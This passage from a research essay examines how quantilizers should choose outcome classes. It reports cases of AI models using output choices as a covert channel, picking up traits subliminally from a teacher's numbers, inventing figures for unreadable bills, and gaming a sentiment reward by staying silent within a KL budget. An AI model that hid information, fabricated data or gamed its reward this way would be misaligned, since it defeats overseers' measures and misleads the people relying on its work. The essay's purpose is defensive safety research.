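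They describe the danger in two ways. The AI might optimize a second, secret reward, or it might use its choice among solutions as an information channel. They think blocking the channel would also largely prevent the AI from optimizing a secret reward, because a choice that can carry little information is hard to use for any other goal.

The natural remedy is to have the AI choose at random, giving each solution a probability that depends only on its visible reward, so that the choice can't carry hidden information. Pfau and Irving expect that finding such a policy is usually intractable. A training method that falls short of this but rewards randomness can get that randomness from details that don't matter, such as variable names in a program.

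The arithmetic is simple. The randomness of a string of text is the randomness of its meaning plus the randomness of the wording given the meaning:

$$H(\text{string})=H(\text{meaning})+H(\text{string}\mid\text{meaning}).$$

Suppose a program can have one of two designs, one with a security flaw, and either design allows about a million sets of variable names. An AI that always picks the flawed design but chooses the names at random has about 20 bits of randomness, while one that tosses a coin between the designs and always uses the same names has one bit. A method that rewarded randomness measured over strings would score the first AI higher, even though it always writes the flaw.

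Pfau and Irving propose a game instead. One player, Bob, secretly chooses a test for some property, and the other, Alice, then produces a solution. Alice wins if her solution doesn't have the property. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a solution that scores about as well without it. Alice therefore does badly if she keeps favouring a property she could avoid without scoring much worse. If Bob's tests have to be short written descriptions, they can pick out meaningful properties but not arbitrary changes of variable names. If every bad solution has a good one nearby with a similar score, then at least half of Alice's solutions are good in the ideal form of the game.

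A guarantee of one half is modest, and a commenter on the post argued that it might be worse than no guarantee. If Bob could test for the absence of a bad property as easily as for its presence, the game might cause an AI that would always have behaved well to behave badly half the time. The reply was that most of Bob's useful tests would be unrelated to safety, and that a good AI would already be close to the ideal solution. Pfau and Irving leave open how well the game works with realistic limits on computation.

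The commenter preferred to have people continue the AI's work from various points, train a model to imitate them, and penalize the AI for departing from that model. This is closer to a quantilizer, because it uses human behaviour to choose among acceptable solutions. It also has the drawback of a fine record. The reply pointed out that this method needs a continuing supply of human work and could limit the AI to what people can do.

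### Traits passed on through numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning show that a choice among seemingly equivalent outputs can carry information that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

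The effect can be very strong, but it is fragile. In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 97.9% after it, in a test that opened with the same standing instructions as the training examples. With different instructions, the share was 0.9%. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a suitably sized add-on to the model, using a common, low-compute method called LoRA. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Cloud and colleagues had found it more reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same limits apply there.

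*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) later found the same effect in models that handle images as well as text, where it grew stronger with more of the teacher's data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as one kind of "covert influence", in which a student picks up a teacher's bias from data where a person or an AI judge can see little or no trace of it.

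In these experiments the secret is the teacher's instruction and the observer is the student. A preference for wolves is harmless. The student also usually starts from the same model as the teacher, so an ordinary recipient of office email would learn nothing this way. The risk is greater if the office later uses its assistant's emails to train another assistant. A record that listed only each email's topic and format would put a biased assistant's emails in the same classes as an unbiased one's, and the difference might appear only in the new assistant's behaviour.

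## Fine classes that leave machine actions without a human counterpart

A designer could respond to each of these problems by adding facts to the outcome record, such as how many emails went out that day, how the machine got its result, or whether the message disclosed a secret. But each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible classes, while the number of recorded human actions stays the same. Soon most classes contain no human action, and a quantilizer can't use them.

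### How detail empties classes

Suppose an office has records of 500 emails that people sent. Each email falls into one class, so at most 500 classes contain a human action.

| Yes-or-no facts | Possible classes | Empty classes (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 524 (51%) |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,076 (99.95%) |

The real numbers will be higher because people repeat themselves. Even if human emails were equally likely to fall into any of the 1,024 classes, some of the 500 would share a class by chance, so they would occupy only about 396 classes. The empty classes would hold about 61% of the human probability, so most of the emails people sent next would fall into a class with no recording.

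Some classes are empty only because data are scarce. A kind of email that makes up one in a thousand has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 500, and more recordings would eventually fill its class. Other classes will stay empty however long the office keeps recording, because they contain actions no person could perform, such as typing 300 words in a tenth of a second. Still others contain actions that people could take but never would, such as emailing a colleague's medical file to a newspaper, and the designer wants those classes to stay empty.

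The recordings alone don't show why a class is empty. If 500 emails include none of a certain kind, the designer can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.6%. That bound gives little reassurance, because a 0.01-quantilizer could raise a probability of 0.6% to 60%.

If the base distribution is the recordings themselves and every email is in its own class, each of the 500 emails has probability 0.002. A 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the 50 best and reproduces every recorded detail. If those details include keystrokes, a machine that writes directly to the mail server can't reproduce any of the emails, so the share of the base distribution it can reach is zero and there is nothing to quantilize. A small positive share is also a problem, because the limit on hidden cost rises as the share falls.

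Robot designers face a similar trade-off. A robot arm can move by any amount, so designers often divide the possible movements into a finite number of groups before they train a network on human demonstrations. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) lists better coverage from limited data among the benefits. But the robot makes one representative movement from each group, and the difference between that movement and the person's causes an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

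To analyse this error, Cao and Xie divide each group's probability among its actions in the same proportions as the expert. If the expert never uses a group, there are no proportions to copy, so they use an arbitrary distribution. This is acceptable in their proof, but a quantilizer's designer would have to be more careful, because if an imitator gave such a group any probability, a high-scoring action in it could rank first.

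### One set of keys for people and machines

Carey's experiments largely avoided empty classes because people and programs used the same simple controls. Each of the three tasks had a flawed score that the programs could access and a true score that Carey used to evaluate them.

| Task | Flawed score | True score | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car between two hills | Position to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
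| Hopping robot | Forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Pinball | Game score | Game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers beat these optimizers, but beat plain imitation only with the robot. As $q$ fell, the flawed score rose for the car and the robot, as expected. In pinball it showed no clear trend, which suggests that the trained programs approximated true quantilizers poorly.

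The robot has three joints and accepts any amount of force on each. To let people control it from a keyboard, Carey assigned two keys to each joint and limited the force to full forward, full backward or none. This left $3^3=27$ possible actions at each moment. Carey and a student volunteer then played for about four hours and produced thousands of recordings.

Even so, the program didn't always act within the human set. For each joint, a small neural network predicted which force a person would choose, and the program applied the average of the predicted forces. If the network gave full forward force a probability of 0.6 and no force 0.4, the robot applied 0.6 of full force, which no player could do. That action has no human counterpart if the record keeps exact forces, but it does if the record rounds each force to the nearest one the keys allow.

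Sharing a keyboard also doesn't help much when a single action spans many moments of play. Ten moments allow $27^{10}$ sequences, about 200 trillion, so a few thousand recordings cover almost none of them. The programs could still act in situations nobody had recorded because the networks generalized from similar recorded ones.

### How much office work people and agents have in common

Office workers and AI agents don't choose from the same set of individual actions. Wang and colleagues found that the two had 83.0% of their broad steps in common, but the researchers first had to make very different recordings comparable. Even after they merged repeated keypresses and scrolls, a person's recording averaged 981 actions and an agent's 34. Their software cut each recording where the screen changed sharply. A language model then joined neighbouring pieces that belonged together and described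 the goal of each joined piece. A language model also paired the human steps with the agent's, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand.

The result depends on which people and agents one compares. Agents that finished the task matched people who worked without AI on 84.4% of steps, compared with 74.6% for all human–agent pairs. Two people matched each other on 83.5% of steps, so at this level a capable agent resembles a person about as closely as another person does. The match also varied by type of work. It was 90.0% in engineering but 72.1% in design, where it was not significantly better than chance. In design tasks, agents mostly set up tools and wrote web pages, while people browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas.

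A match between broad steps can also hide a serious difference. In one task, an agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues found that their descriptions of such steps often just repeated the user's instruction, which would put invented data in the same class as honest data entry. A more detailed description could separate the two. But one level down, the agents' match with people who didn't write programs was already between 3.3% and 10.0%, depending on the agent. (These percentages count steps, so they aren't reachable shares, but they suggest how quickly one might fall.)

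Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*. They scored how closely the recurring patterns in two recordings agreed, on a scale up to 100. For clicks and keys, an agent compared with sighted people scored 42.8, while sighted people compared with one another scored 86.2. The corresponding scores were 73.5 and 76.8 for methods such as opening or editing a file, and 77.5 and 76.8 for goals.

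The same click can belong to different methods, so a record of clicks is not strictly finer than a record of methods. This is also why people can be less alike in their methods than in their clicks and keys, as sighted and blind people were in 7 of 30 tasks. A designer who wants a finer record therefore has to record both methods and clicks.

Restricting the machine's controls makes its actions match people's more closely, as it did for Carey. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared blind people with an agent that also used only a keyboard and a screen reader, the score for clicks and keys was 88.7, but the agent used only 102 different keystrokes and shortcuts, while the people used 225. Both kinds of agent also tended to skip things that people did along the way, such as looking for help or closing extra windows. If the outcome record included these, an agent that did the main job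 perfectly could still produce an outcome in a class that people seldom reach.

When AI agents work through text commands, their methods differ from people's even when the results are equally good. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of people's command-line work into tasks for AI agents, with automatic tests of the final result. For each task that an agent solved, they divided the number of commands it shared with the human solution by the number that either had used. The median was 21.4%. One task was to extract login details from recorded network traffic. The human solution used ettercap, while agents used tshark and Python. The two solutions shared no commands, but the tests accepted both.

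A quantilizer whose record listed commands could not have used the agents' solution. But Chu and colleagues had only one human recording for each task, and other specialists might well have chosen tshark, so the class of tshark solutions may be empty only for lack of data. Recording more office workers, by contrast, won't fill the class of emails sent at a machine's speed, because no office worker sends them that fast.

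### Predicting one person too well

More data about people can also make the base distribution narrower, a problem Wei Dai raised with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A machine that predicts a person very well will usually assign nearly all the probability to one action, leaving almost no other actions to choose from. If it predicts badly, much of the spread in its predictions comes from its own errors.

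Suppose a predictor gives 0.99 to the email that a worker will send and spreads the other 0.01 over mistaken guesses. If the mistakes score higher than the real email, a 0.1-quantilizer sends one of them 10% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer sends one every time. Lowering $q$ to get more from the worker's abilities would then only make the predictor's errors more likely to be chosen. Dai considered having people act unpredictably on purpose, but asked how they were supposed to do that.

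Shah had no great answer, but suggested varying the person's starting point, because people often miss a plan they could have followed only because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. The designer could build a distribution by predicting what the person would do after seeing a list of options in a different order, feeling slightly warmer, or thinking of some random word. Shah expected this to work in most cases, but noted that it can go wrong in the worst case. For example, changing the room temperature leads to worse decisions about whether to wear a jacket.

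Choosing the variations is much like choosing an outcome record, because it determines how much detail about the situation the designer holds fixed. Fixing everything about the worker's state may leave only one action, while pooling every worker in every mood gives a wide distribution that includes people who were in no position to send this email. Another participant suggested weighting actions based on their measured impact on the world instead of on human behaviour. The designer would then need a measure of impact that could replace the evidence of what people do safely.

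In a separate discussion, a reader asked Kosoy whether sampling from the user's own policy was too limiting, since the AI could then take only actions that the user would take. Kosoy agreed that it was limiting but said this had to be accepted for the sake of safety. In that proposal, however, quantilization served only to prove that a safe strategy exists. The AI was to maximize expected utility under a do-no-harm constraint, and might find a better strategy, for example by assuming that the user is roughly rational.

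Kosoy added that it matters little whether every action has some positive probability, because a quantilizer will in practice never follow a sufficiently unlikely sequence of actions. If a plan takes 50 steps and the user would take each with probability 0.1, the whole plan has probability $10^{-50}$. A quantilizer that draws once for the whole plan with $q=0.01$ can raise this only to $10^{-48}$. Filling the empty classes with tiny probabilities therefore won't make long, unfamiliar plans available, but it can make short ones available, which makes a learned imitator both appealing and dangerous.

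### An imitator that fills the gaps

The simplest way to fill empty classes is to add one imaginary demonstration to every class. With ten facts, this gives the empty classes at least a third of the probability. With twenty, it gives them 99.9%, because there are more than a million imaginary emails and only 500 real ones. A quantilizer would then choose almost entirely among actions nobody had been seen to take.

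A designer could instead reserve a fixed share of the probability, such as 1%, for all the empty classes together. This works tolerably at $q=0.5$, where unseen actions can make up at most 2% of what the quantilizer does, but at $q=0.01$ they can make up all of it.

Language models fill gaps more intelligently, since they judge an unseen email by its similarity to ones they have seen. But they are still guessing about situations in which they have no human examples. Cohen and colleagues showed that even an ideal imitator would have trouble here. Their Theorem 1 applies to an agent that maximizes an imperfect utility function and has a fixed budget of KL divergence from the imitator. The argument goes as follows:

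1. The imitator considers every policy that a computer program could generate. It starts by giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simple policies get more weight.
2. It watches trusted people act and updates these weights by Bayes' rule.
3. Some event $E$ then happens for the first time.
4. For every program that might describe the people, there is another that behaves identically until $E$ and then pursues the agent's utility function. This program is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, which is enough to describe $E$, the utility function and a target level of utility, and to search for a policy that reaches the target.
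5. Since $E$ has never happened before, both programs made the same predictions about everything the people did. The human data therefore can't favour either one, and the program that switches keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

Adding up the weights, the switching programs hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total. If $\xi$ is the imitator and $\pi^*$ is the near-optimal policy they switch to, then for any sequence of actions $a$ after the event,

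$$\xi(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a).$$

The divergence of $\pi^*$ from the imitator is therefore at most $\Delta$ bits. An agent with a budget of $\Delta$ bits can follow $\pi^*$ after the event, even if the trusted people would never do anything like it.

The inequality also applies to a quantilizer. Suppose $\pi^*$ is a fixed plan and $\Delta$ is 20 bits, so the imitator gives the plan a probability of at least about one in a million. If $q$ is smaller than that, the quantilizer always follows this plan or one that scores at least as well. If $q=0.001$ and the plan has the highest score and this minimum probability, the quantilizer follows it about once in a thousand draws. An agent with the corresponding KL budget of about 10 bits could follow it more than half the time. The quantilizer is much safer here, but it still does something that people never do, so no multiple of the human level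 of harm bounds the harm it may cause.

More human data hardly helps. It affects the bound only because simple events gradually get used up, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The calendar alone provides regular new events with short descriptions, such as the first message of a new year, and a patient agent could imitate people until one occurred.

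The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run exactly, and how much it matters in practice depends on the size of $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ were 200 bits, the guaranteed probability would be too small for any practical quantilizer to exploit. The theorem also doesn't show that near-optimal behaviour is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from other work on imperfect utility functions.

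### When an act counts as new

In the theorem, an event can be any set of possible histories, including one defined by an action's effect. Cohen and colleagues give the example that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Whether this is new depends on how it is described. If an office records only that somebody sent an email, it has already recorded the same event thousands of times. If it records the recipient, the first email to the White House is unprecedented. If it records the exact text and the second of sending, every email is unprecedented.

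A coarse record therefore gives the switching programs few events to wait for, though it can't remove all of them. Even if every entry read "email sent", the ten-thousandth entry would still be a new event. In a fine record every entry is new, but most take many bits to describe because the description has to include the whole text. Those entries matter little to the theorem, which relies on events that are both new and simple. Adding facts to the record also creates more events of that kind, such as the first email to a government address or the first one sent on a Sunday night.

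### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. In their experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model played the student. The agent earned more when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

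With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program scored as neutral, and this was better than risking a negative reply. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. Mixtral then gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used very few more. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats it could do only part of this, but it still left many replies empty.

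Raising an event's probability from one in 22,000 to certainty takes a divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from human behavior.

In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. Doubling the conversation's length without raising the budget didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

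These budgets are very large for a quantilizer, corresponding to $q$ of about one in 22,000 and one in 500 million, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer has only 2.3 nats. The experiment also supports only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out while using little of its budget, but the theorem concerns a policy that is simple because it is optimal, and silence isn't simple for that reason. A teacher that stays silent is a mild failure, though the agent found this behaviour without anyone pointing it out.

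### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues recommend the imitator designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which assigns probability to an action only when all of its plausible models of the people do. The imitator ranks its models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to choose.

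For example, suppose two models remain. One assigns probability 0.6 to a worker replying to an email and 0.4 to the worker forwarding it. The other assigns 0.7 to replying, 0.1 to forwarding and 0.2 to deleting. The imitator replies with probability 0.6, forwards with probability 0.1 and never deletes. It asks for help the remaining 30% of the time.

If one of the remaining models is exactly right about people, no action can have a higher probability under the imitator, $\nu(a)$, than under the human distribution, $p(a)$. A quantilizer can treat asking for help as one more action, with the leftover probability, and then

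$$Q(a)\;\le\;\frac{\nu(a)}{q}\;\le\;\frac{p(a)}{q}$$

for every action it chooses itself. This restores Taylor's limit relative to the people and not just to an imitation of them. If the actions on which the models agree hold less than $q$ of the probability, the quantilizer has to ask some of the time, however low asking scores.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left.

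The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum, so questions become rarer over time. But if all the models start with equal weight, the bound on that sum is about $2\times10^{50}$ for the travel agent, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The proof also requires one of the models to be exactly right and $\alpha$ to be well below that model's starting weight. If $\alpha$ is a hundredth of that weight, the right model stays in the set with probability at least 99%. The designer doesn't know which model is right, so they have to guess its weight. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement and more questions.

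Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. One could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. A fine outcome record makes this harder. With a million classes and 500 emails, reasonable models will assign different probabilities to almost everything, so the lowest will be close to zero and the machine will ask about nearly every email.

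Asking for help fills classes that are empty for lack of data, because each answer is a new demonstration, though it can't fill classes that no human action could belong to. If the record includes keystrokes, the models' predictions of what an office worker would type may come to agree perfectly, but a machine that can only call the mail server still has no matching action. It would have to hand every email back to a person unless the designer let it fall back on a coarser class.

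## Ways to choose how coarse the classes should be

A record that is too coarse puts harmful methods in the same class as harmless ones, and one that is too fine can leave the machine with nothing it may do. Researchers in planning, robotics and the philosophy of probability have had to decide which things to treat as the same, and a designer can try their rules on a single case.

Suppose an office asks its assistant, a quantilizer, to invite people to an evening lecture. The whole job counts as one action, so the quantilizer draws once, and utility is the expected number of sign-ups. The table lists four plans with invented figures. Each plan does the same harm whether a person or the assistant carries it out.

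| Plan | Human probability | Sign-ups | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email ten colleagues | 0.20 | 6 | 1 |
| Email last year's 40 guests separately | 0.75 | 20 | 4 |
| Email the 40 guests with every address visible | 0.05 | 22 | 40 |
| Email 10,000 strangers from a bought list | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

Showing the addresses brings in a couple more people, who like to see who else is coming. The human does 5.2 units of harm on average, so the original limit at $q=0.1$ is 52. If every plan has its own class, the quantilizer never writes to the strangers. It shows the addresses half the time and writes separately the other half, for an average harm of 22 units.

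### Grouping by what the utility function measures

Planning researchers often shrink a problem by state abstraction, which means treating a group of situations as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the existing methods into one framework. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize its five rules. From strictest to loosest, two states may share a group if they have:

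- the same rewards and the same chances of leading to each other group, a condition called bisimulation;
- the same long-run reward for each action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
- the same long-run reward for each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the same best action, with the same value;
- the same best action.

With any of the first four rules, the best policy for the smaller problem is also best for the original. The last rule doesn't guarantee this.

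All five rules preserve something about reward. The simplest way to apply them to the lecture is to group plans by expected sign-ups. This puts writing separately to the 40 guests in the same class as writing to the 10,000 strangers. Under an even split, the assistant's average harm in that class is 502 units, compared with 4 for people. If the quantilizer breaks ties in proportion to base probability, its overall average harm rises from 22 to 271, more than five times the original limit. This can happen whenever plans with equal utility differ in hidden harm.

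Bisimulation is stricter because it also compares what happens later. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes that bisimulation groups states only when both their rewards and transitions match. If mass mailing led a mail provider to block the office's account, next year's lecture would get fewer sign-ups, and bisimulation would separate the two plans. But if the strangers just deleted the message, nothing that affects future sign-ups would change, so bisimulation would not separate them.

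A small test world built by Walsh and colleagues illustrates this. Each state had a colour and a counter, and the agent could raise the counter whenever it liked. They tried three of the five rules, and all three discarded the counter because its value never affected the reward. This was correct for their purpose, but in an office the number of emails sent could be such a counter, and the same rules would discard it too.

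### Grouping by hidden cost

A designer who knew each plan's hidden harm could put two plans in the same class exactly when they do equal harm. The ratio $k$ between machine and human harm within a class would then be 1. This is the coarsest record that guarantees $k=1$ under every within-class rule, because any other record whose classes contain only equally harmful plans splits these classes further. Making a record coarser never lowers the reachable share $\rho$, so this record has the lowest limit on harm of any that guarantee $k=1$.

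The four lecture plans all do different amounts of harm, so each keeps its own class and the quantilizer's average stays at 22. But the rule would allow some new methods. If texting the 40 guests did 4 units of harm, it would join the class of separate emails, even if nobody in the office ever sends texts.

Philosophers of probability face a similar choice in the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, as Hájek describes in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. For example, 1% of all guests might complain about an invitation, but 5% of those who receive it on a Sunday. Hans Reichenbach proposed using the most specific class with reliable and fairly precise statistics, according to *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*. Wesley Salmon preferred the broadest homogeneous class, meaning that no further relevant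 division would change the probability. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* quotes his requirement that classes be "objectively homogeneous".

For outcome records, Reichenbach's rule means adding detail as long as there are enough human examples. It would split invitations by font as readily as by whether they reveal private addresses. Grouping by hidden cost is closer to Salmon's rule, because it separates outcomes only by differences that affect harm.

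The planning algorithm in Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* makes similar distinctions. It starts from any grouping of states and finds the coarsest refinement of it in which, for each action, the states in a group have the same chances of moving to each other group. A designer could start with a grouping by present harm and let the algorithm add the distinctions that predict later harm. For example, saving the guest list in a public folder may hurt nobody today, but the chance of harm tomorrow is different than if it were saved in a private one.

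Hájek doubts that one can escape the reference class problem by changing what probability means. People usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability through frequencies, but Hájek argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations have it too. So a designer who replaced the office's records with a language model's degree of belief that a person would "do this" would still have to decide how to describe "this". *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem across many predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Such tools would therefore be more useful for estimating complaints over thousands of routine invitations than for judging a single plan that nobody has tried.

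### The circularity objection

The obvious objection to grouping by hidden cost is that it is circular, because the designer would have to know the costs, and quantilization was meant to work without that knowledge.

The reply is that the designer needs to know only which variables the cost may depend on. Suppose that

$$c(a)=g(v(a)),$$

where $v(a)$ lists those variables for action $a$ and $g$ is unknown. If the outcome record is $v$, then every action in a class has the same cost, so $k=1$ whatever $g$ is. With ten yes-or-no variables, $g$ could assign 1,024 different amounts of harm, and the designer need not know any of them. It is much easier to say that the harm of an invitation may depend on its recipients, and on what it discloses, than to say how bad each disclosure is.

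Walsh and colleagues use a cautious rule of this kind to carry an abstraction from old tasks to a new one, keeping any feature that was relevant in at least one old task. A designer could do the same with several guesses about the cost function. If one guess concerns wasted time and another privacy, the record would include everything that matters under either. Walsh and colleagues warn that their method may miss features if there are few old tasks or the new one is unusual, and a designer with few guesses runs the same risk.

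The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the designer still has to claim that nothing outside the list affects harm. But leaving out a variable that matters is much worse than including one that doesn't, because the omission can raise $k$ without limit, while an unnecessary variable only lowers the reachable share. If each unnecessary variable left the machine able to match 90% of the remaining human probability, 20 of them would leave about 12%, and the limit on harm would be roughly eight times as high. That is a drawback, but the designer can measure it, and so should usually include doubtful variables until the reachable share becomes too small.

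### Lists of features of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, choose variables on nearly the opposite principle. They want an AI that hardly changes the world, so they describe each possible world by a list of features and treat two worlds as equivalent if their lists agree. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would use millions or billions of such features, so varied that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some. They don't suppose that harm depends on these features in particular.

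The AI then pays a penalty for making any list more or less likely than it would have been if nobody had turned the AI on:

$$R=\max_V\big|P(V\mid\text{on})-P(V\mid\text{off})\big|.$$

A quantilizer's record can't include billions of facts, because the weather alone would put each day's actions in a different class. But it could include an action's predicted effects, rounded so that tiny differences disappear. Neither a person's invitation nor the assistant's has any predictable effect on Io, so recording effects there wouldn't put the two invitations in different classes. A plan that took over the stock exchange would be in a separate class, from which people never choose actions. Armstrong and Levinstein leave out features tied too closely to the AI being on, such as how much electricity it uses.

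Such a list might therefore be easy to add to a record, but it would help little with the lecture, because neither ten thousand unwanted emails nor a visible address changes the air pressure in Dhaka.

Comparing a machine with people, rather than with no machine, also avoids a problem. Taylor and colleagues point out that Armstrong and Levinstein's measure doesn't separate the intended consequences of success from side effects. An AI that builds a house might lower its measured impact by preventing the owner from moving in. Likewise, the assistant might lower its measured impact if the guests signed up and then stayed at home. When people send invitations, guests come to the lecture, so a full hall counts as normal in a record based on human invitations.

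### Learning the groups from demonstrations

A designer could let software find the groups in human behaviour instead of writing a list. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2021) did this for simulated robots. One was a hand with at least 24 separate controls, which would have had about 16 million possible actions at each moment even with two settings per control. Its method, AQuaDem, trains a network on human demonstrations to propose a few candidate actions for each situation, and a second program learns which candidate to take.

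If a person takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the network's $K$ candidates are $\Psi_1(s),\dots,\Psi_K(s)$, the network's error is

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\left(\frac{-\|\Psi_k(s)-a\|^2}{T}\right).$$

One candidate close to $a$ is enough to make this error small, so different candidates can represent different ways of doing the task. The temperature $T$ controls how much the other candidates matter. At high temperatures, all the candidates move towards the average human action. If the temperature is too low, a candidate can lie far from anything people did with almost no penalty, and Dadashi and colleagues saw such candidates appear in a simple grid world. A quantilizer would have to give these candidates zero probability, but a program that only maximizes reward could choose them freely.

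With 25 demonstrations of each hand task, 10 candidates worked better than 15 or 20. For a robot arm at a desk, Dadashi and colleagues used 50 recordings of a person playing freely with the objects. They tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 candidates, and 30 worked best, which fits the wider range of behaviour in free play. In the hand tasks, the method failed completely when the network produced the same candidates in every situation.

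In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues extended this approach from single movements to short sequences. Their system, MAQ, compresses segments of human demonstrations into a small set of codes. A second program picks a code, and a decoder turns it into up to nine consecutive movements suited to the situation. They tested MAQ on the same hand tasks: opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball.

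Adding MAQ to RLPD, a strong learning algorithm, raised one measure of similarity to human movement from 0.10 to 0.56. On this scale, a random program scores 0, and 1 means as similar as people are to each other. RLPD's average success rate fell from 68% to 52%, but adding MAQ to two weaker algorithms raised theirs. Guo and colleagues also showed 19 people pairs of videos and asked them to pick the human. The participants wrongly chose the program 39% of the time with MAQ and 24% without it.

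Guo and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 codes, and the similarity scores hardly changed. Lengthening the segments from one movement to nine raised the success rate from 25% to 52% and generally increased similarity. For these tasks, segment length mattered more than the number of groups. But the test measured only how human the movements looked, so a designer can't use it to decide how many groups would keep hidden harm low.

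Neither system is a quantilizer, because the second program may use a rare human movement all the time. One could turn the codes into a base distribution by weighting each by the share of human segments it represents. But a 200-step task contains about 22 nine-step segments, so drawing each separately at $q=0.5$ could make a particular sequence about four million times as likely as under the base distribution.

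Learned groups may also miss differences that matter for harm. The two emails to last year's guests could have the same text and differ only in how they list the recipients. Software trained to reproduce emails from a few codes could easily put them in the same group, because getting one field wrong adds little to its error. Taylor and colleagues consider a similar approach, in which software finds the important features of some examples and generates new ones that share them. They warn that the software may accept strange objects as good matches.

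Another problem is that variables that rise and fall together among people may not do so in a machine. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a neural network trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead, because the two sets of pictures were taken on different days. Similarly, if each email in an office takes about a minute to write, the time spent closely tracks the number of emails, and software looking for a short description might keep only the time. An assistant that sent 10,000 emails in a minute would then be in the same class as a person who sent one.

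### Similar instead of identical

Exact matching is often impractical because in some environments no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) observe in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. They find that an agent can still act nearly optimally when similar situations are grouped together. The limit on hidden cost similarly allows for small differences, since an average excess of $\delta$ within classes adds at most $\delta/q$.

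Similarity isn't transitive, though, as in the example of the emails that arrived a few minutes apart, and making it transitive lets small differences add up. If mailings that differ by one email are equivalent, then after 9,999 steps a single email is equivalent to 10,000. A percentage threshold has the same problem. If sizes within 10% of each other count as similar, a few dozen steps put every size from 10 to 10,000 into one class, so the mailing to 40 guests is again equivalent to the one to 10,000 strangers.

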